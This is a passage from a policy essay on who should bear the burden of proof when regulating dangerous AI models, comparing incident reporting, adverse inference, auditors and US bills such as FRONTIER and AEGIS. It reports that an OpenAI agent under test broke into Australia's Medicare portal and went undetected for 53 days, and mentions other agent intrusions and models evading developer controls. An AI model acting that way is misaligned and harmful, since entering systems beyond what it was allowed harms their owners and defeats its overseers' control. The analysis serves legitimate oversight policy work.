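The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute about schooling for a disabled child. The parents argued that the school district should have to defend its plan because it had more information. The Court put the burden of proof on the parents, as the party seeking a change. It accepted that schools had an information advantage, but noted that Congress had given parents the right to see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation of their child.

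The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on regulators only if they get rights at least as strong as the parents' rights. Parents can take their child to another expert without the school's cooperation, but a regulator can't take a closed model to one unless the developer hands it over or lets testers in. The EU can already demand this kind of access, Australia plans to give a new regulator the power to conduct independent evaluations, and some American bills would require developers to provide access.

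Compulsory access deals directly with biased testing because the regulator can choose its own tasks and put in its own effort. Compulsory access also leaves the burden of persuasion on the state. But the regulator has to know which models exist, and a right to inspect released models wouldn't have led anyone to the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

### Incident reporting

Australia's response to the Medicare break-in focuses on that problem. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, though it didn't publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The government hasn't yet set a deadline for reports and plans to introduce the legislation in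 2027.

If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have known by about 14 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. That deadline would not have shortened the 53 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. To do that, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told parliament in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this was why OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

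A duty to report incidents can discourage a company from looking for them unless it also has a duty to monitor. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it searched old records that it could have left alone. Companies have withheld damaging information before, as Metabolife did with its customers' complaints about ephedra. The Australian review suggested considering protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Such protections should help, but the public may find it hard to accept leniency towards a company whose agent broke into a government website.

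Reporting duties leave the burden of persuasion on the state, and someone still has to act on the reports. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police told the Australian inquiry they had not started an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also reports that the agent broke no existing law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised access to computers. No court has tested these views.

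### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company continuously, with access to its models and records before release. The METR and Redwood investigators worked this way at OpenAI for six days, after something had gone wrong. Evaluators who had been there since May could have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI missed and seen how much effort its staff put into elicitation.

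Outside investigators' value to a regulator depends on whom they may tell about their findings. If the developer chooses them, limits what they see and edits their reports, they may improve its safety work without giving the state any evidence. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the joint report on the forum LessWrong, wanted AI companies to give investigators the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. The commenter suggested that legislators should consider compelling this access for serious incidents if companies wouldn't volunteer it.

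Evaluators with powers like those could act as witnesses for either side, and the state would still have to prove its case. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak.

### Adverse inference

Under the rule of adverse inference, a tribunal may presume that withheld evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. A law would apply this rule if it let an agency presume that a model is dangerous when its developer refuses access to it. The rule can also cover test results and logs, including any that a developer benefits from not having kept. If a developer ran 640 tasks on its model but handed over the results of only 40, in which the model succeeded 24 times, the tribunal could infer that the other 600 results were worse for the developer.

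The inference is weaker when the developer has another reason for secrecy, such as protecting customers' data or keeping a dangerous method from spreading. A closed hearing would deal with most of those cases. Tribunals also need to distinguish concealment from carelessness. American federal courts let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to keep them from the other side.

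A tribunal can draw an adverse inference from missing evidence only if it knows the evidence is missing. In July 2026 nobody could have accused OpenAI of withholding the Medicare logs, because OpenAI hadn't found the break-in. Adverse inference therefore works only if developers have a duty to keep records. Ideally, a public register would also list the tests each developer has started, so that a missing result is visible.

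If the tribunal may draw the inference but doesn't have to, the state still bears the burden of persuasion, with some extra evidence in its favour. If the law requires the tribunal to presume danger until the developer disproves it, the burden moves to the developer that withheld the evidence. Most supporters of a state-burden rule could probably accept that shift.

The Australian review also suggested exploring a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors might have to prove that failure, which would be difficult when the company has the records of what it did. Or they might have to prove only the harm, and the company would have to show that it took reasonable steps. Australia already does this for foreign bribery, where a company escapes liability for an associate's bribe if it proves that it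 had adequate procedures. A similar AI offence would put the burden on the developer only after the harm, so a model could still be released while its danger was in doubt.

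## American proposals for stopping a dangerous model

Incident reports and adverse inference help a government build its case against a model, but someone still has to decide whether that case is strong enough. By December 2026, American politicians and one AI developer had proposed several ways to make that decision, and most of the proposals leave the burden of persuasion on the state. They differ on whether the government must convince a judge or only its own officials, and on whether people can use the model before the decision is made. Congress hadn't passed any of them.

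### Montana's right to compute

Montana already had a strict rule putting the burden of proof on the state for restrictions on computing in general. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) treats owning and using computers as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state constitution. Its operative sentence, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), requires restrictions on using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The sentence doesn't specify who must demonstrate this, but it would make little sense to require it of the person whose computer the state wants to restrict. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which praises the Act, also reads it as putting the burden on the government.

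The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) says a compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". Montana therefore has to justify its remedy as well as prove the danger. EPA lost most of its asbestos ban over a similar requirement. Suppose Montana banned people from running an open-weight model that had solved 24 of 40 hacking tasks. Even if a 160-task test then put the model clearly above a 50% threshold, an owner could argue that the state should have punished hackers instead of banning the model's use.

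The Act binds Montana's state and local governments but not the federal government. It protects only lawful purposes, so the state might argue that a new law had made a particular use unlawful and therefore unprotected. A later legislature can also amend the Act, unless the courts agree that the state constitution already contained the right it protects.

### Who could stop a model

In October 2026 Politico reported on the AEGIS Act, a draft bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. Anthropic would be one of the companies it regulated. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or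 a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the Commerce Department couldn't suspend a model itself, even after concluding that the risk was imminent. It would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, and no other agency or official could suspend a model either.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures for deaths and damage but gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Under section 8, the Secretary may suspend or restrict a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" and must put the facts and reasons in writing.

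The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides there isn't time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a fresh finding.

This bill uses "imminent" more broadly than usual. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and says a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". The risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster could be years away. Commerce could therefore argue that any released model with a material risk of catastrophe qualifies. Whether it could make the same argument under AEGIS depends on how that draft defines "imminent".

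The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make government action depend on an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. OpenAI had admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack two days before the bill appeared, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model can't meet that condition unless the law counts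 it and its predecessors as one system.

Other proposals would act earlier. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models, but a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require developers to demonstrate that their models are safe.

Senate talks have concerned a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable precautions. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. A duty of care doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. If it followed ordinary negligence law, the state or an injured person would have to prove that the developer was careless, as under the final version of SB 1047. Congress could instead require the developer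 to prove that it was careful.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | Who must show what | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Compute Act | Montana law since 2025 | A court, if someone challenges a restriction | State: restriction is "demonstrably necessary" | Computing stays lawful |
| AEGIS Act | Anthropic's draft, known from press reports | Federal judge | Commerce: imminent risk above the death or damage figures | Model stays lawful |
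| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Introduced, under revision | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary: "adequate evidence" of imminent catastrophic risk | Model stays lawful, and existing orders lapse |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | System keeps running |
| American AI Security Act | Proposed | Government, with a National Security Agency review | Government must finish its review in time | Release goes ahead |
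| Senate duty of care | Talks reported | Probably a court | Probably the plaintiff: lack of care | Model probably stays lawful |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Plan | Probably whoever grants the charter | Developer: safety | No release, if a charter is required first |

### A borderline result from an auditor

Suppose an outside auditor tests an unreleased model at one of the largest developers, and the model solves 24 of 40 hacking tasks. Suppose also that Commerce considers a true success rate above 50% dangerous, though neither AEGIS (as reported) nor FRONTIER contains such a figure.

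Under FRONTIER, the auditor must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it determines that the developer's safeguards are inadequate and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Safeguards are inadequate if the model's expected benefits don't outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor with 24 successes could honestly say that it had determined neither inadequacy nor imminent risk, so doubt at this stage favours the developer.

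The result would still reach Commerce, because the auditor must report at least every six months and list any weakness it has found. An auditor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. A cautious auditor will therefore tend to report doubtful results, which partly offsets its interest in pleasing the developer that hired it.

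Commerce could then require another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the result. It wouldn't need to show danger first, so FRONTIER avoids the problem with the 1976 chemicals law, which required some evidence of risk before regulators could order tests. If a 160-task test produced 96 successes, the probability that the true success rate was above 50% would rise from about 89% to about 99%, assuming every rate was equally likely beforehand. But a larger test could also be inconclusive, since 83 successes would put the probability at only about 68%.

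The bill sets no standard of proof for a preliminary determination, so the Secretary could probably suspend the model based on the first 24 successes, without waiting for the larger test. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer would see everything the Secretary had relied on.

At the hearing, the Secretary would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as a burden of justifying the order, but it may not be hard to meet. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If the hearing officer adopted that meaning, 24 successes would probably be adequate evidence of hacking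 ability, though the Secretary would also need evidence connecting that ability to a catastrophe.

A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under FRONTIER, the state would therefore bear the burden of persuasion but could count much of the uncertainty in measurements against the developer, as OSHA could after the benzene ruling. The Secretary also wouldn't have to weigh the model's benefits or rule out milder remedies before issuing an order, so EPA would have had a far easier time regulating asbestos under a similar law.

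Under AEGIS, the same 24 successes would probably not be enough to stop the model. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and Commerce would then have to persuade a judge. Press accounts of the draft don't give a standard of proof. If the judge applied the usual civil standard, Commerce could show that the model's success rate was more likely than not above 50%. But it would also have to show that the hacking ability created an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the developer could reply that it hadn't released the model and would add safeguards first. Until the judge ruled, the developer could keep using the model or release it.

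### Would the state have enough evidence?

FRONTIER would give the government much better evidence about the largest developers than it has now. The developers' auditors could demand unredacted records and access to systems, and would have to keep their supporting material for five years. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and both of OpenAI's break-ins began with such models.

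The power to issue orders under Section 8 covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Full safety audits are required only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $1 billion in spending and modest revenue also needs a yearly audit, but that audit only checks whether it follows its own safety plan. If the plan included a 40-task test with weak elicitation, the company could pass the audit by running that test.

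FRONTIER also doesn't require developers to announce a release in advance. They can publish their risk assessments at the same time as the model. An auditor inside a large company might well know that a release was coming, but Commerce might not hear about a smaller company's model until the day it was released, which would be too late to stop an open-weight model.

A company that refuses its auditor access faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day and possibly an injunction. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a violation lasting a year would cost less than 2% of that revenue. Section 8 doesn't provide for an adverse inference against a company that refuses access. Adding one would help the state more than raising the fine, because the company would then risk being unable to release its model.

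Incident reports are less useful in a borderline case, because a worrying test score isn't an incident. FRONTIER requires developers to report an incident, such as a "loss of control", within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. The Medicare break-in might have qualified once OpenAI found it.

Anthropic published a policy framework in June and says that AEGIS represents the proposals in it. The framework would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and the freedom to publish their disagreements with the company (Anthropic, 2026). It also suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies couldn't pick lenient ones. FRONTIER requires auditors to be independent of the industry but lets developers choose among licensed auditors. Random assignment seems better, especially if most of the state's evidence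 will come from the auditor.

### Deadlines and defaults

A review deadline can shift the burden of proof to the government even if a law doesn't mention proof. Under the American AI Security Act, the government would review a model before its release, as in a licensing system. But if the reviewers ran out of time, the release would go ahead, even if they still had doubts about the model.

American law already uses both defaults. A drug company can begin a clinical trial if the FDA hasn't objected within 30 days, but it can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Under the 1976 chemicals law, a manufacturer could start making a new chemical if the EPA took no action within 90 days, but Congress removed that default in 2016. Allowing release by default makes much more sense where the agency can still intervene later, as with a trial that doctors are monitoring, than for a model whose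 weights anyone can download.

A developer also gains from delay if it may release a model whenever the agency has not objected by a deadline. It could send incomplete files or answer questions slowly until the deadline passed. Legislators can prevent this by starting the review period only when the file is complete, but then a reluctant agency can keep asking for more documents. A third party would need to settle disputes about whether the file was complete.

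In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would block models by default instead of making regulators prove that they are dangerous. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says the bill would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. If approval is needed, an overworked department can block a model by doing nothing. Dean Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

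FRONTIER's orders expire, so the government has to act again to keep a model off the market. This is an improvement on the June controls, which applied "until further notice". A developer can also ask the Secretary to lift an order and should get an answer within 14 days, but the bill doesn't provide for the order to lapse if the Secretary misses that deadline.

The 45-day limit is also long compared with the controls on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days. Under FRONTIER, a court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A Secretary could therefore take a model offline for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence before a judge.

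### Should a judge have to agree?

The June controls are the best argument for AEGIS, because Commerce acted alone and no neutral body reviewed its decision. FRONTIER would make the process much more open but keep it in one department. The Secretary would issue the order, could appoint the hearing officer and would make the final determination. The bill would also create an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary must consult but can overrule.

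Anthropic's framework listed court enforcement among several "safeguards against overreach", along with a duty to treat equally capable models alike. Under that option, the agency would have to sue before imposing any remedy. This would discourage political shutdowns, because officials would have to present their evidence to an independent federal judge with life tenure and little to gain from helping or punishing a particular AI company. Judges could still be too deferential, as the D.C. Circuit was in the dispute over military contracts.

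To prevent a repeat of June, FRONTIER would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit covers only restrictions imposed for that reason, so a Secretary who restricted a model to keep technology from foreigners might claim that section 8 didn't apply. AEGIS, as reported, would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, which looks harder to evade.

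Critics of AEGIS, including the AI safety advocacy group Encode, think it sets too high a bar and would let the government act only when it is too late. The bar is high. No known break-in by an AI agent has come close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and an attack that killed 40 people wouldn't reach the threshold either. Supporters can answer that the test concerns risk, so a near miss could be good evidence of what might happen next time. FRONTIER uses the same figures, so this criticism applies to it too.

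The damage threshold could be harder to reach than it looks. FRONTIER counts only damage to property or loss of it, and excludes falls in a company's share price. Most of a cyberattack's cost to its victims may come from cancelled work and lost sales, and lawyers could argue about whether those count as loss of property.

The objection about timing is stronger against AEGIS. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but the Commerce Department would first have to gather evidence that the risk was imminent, which takes more than capability tests. By the time it had that evidence, an open-weight model could have been widely copied, and a closed one might already have caused the harm.

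How much this matters depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose leaving a dangerous model in use is nine times as harmful per day as suspending a harmless one, and that a judge would rule correctly after 14 days. An immediate suspension lasting until that ruling would be worthwhile if the model had more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the suspension of a harmless model instead lasted FRONTIER's full 45 days, the threshold would rise to about 26%. Quicker review therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. The threshold would be lower for an open-weight release, because the harm from mistakenly allowing one continues after the judge rules.

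Anthropic's framework included an option for the government to impose a provisional remedy in an imminent emergency. The remedy would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. This seems better than either AEGIS or FRONTIER as they stand, because the government could act on the day it learned of the danger, and a judge would still have to see the evidence within, say, two weeks.

The framework also let the agency seek remedies if an evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to evaluate a model properly. The agency could then win by showing that the testing was poor, without proving the model dangerous. AEGIS, the bill that came from the framework, reportedly allows the government to block a model only for imminent risk, so the developer of a poorly tested model would be less exposed to government action under the bill than under the framework.

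Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to shut down. It has also been through a shutdown, which gives it unusually good reason to worry about how officials would use the power to order one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than FRONTIER, which seems fair.

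### After the November election

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the new Congress meets in January, when any bill that hasn't passed has to start again. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

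President Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

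FRONTIER had looked like the bill most likely to attract that support. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The reported changes don't alter section 8.

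The largest change concerns state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called FRONTIER's earlier draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. On 19 November Trahan published a summary under which the override would become a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive. She hadn't released the full text by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

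Trahan's revision could affect the burden of proof more than anything in section 8. The July version would have barred states from requiring developers to get outside certification for catastrophic risk before a release. Under the revision, a state such as California could try to impose that requirement, but it would have to persuade the courts that a law making developers prove safety is "more protective" than a federal law that makes the government prove danger.
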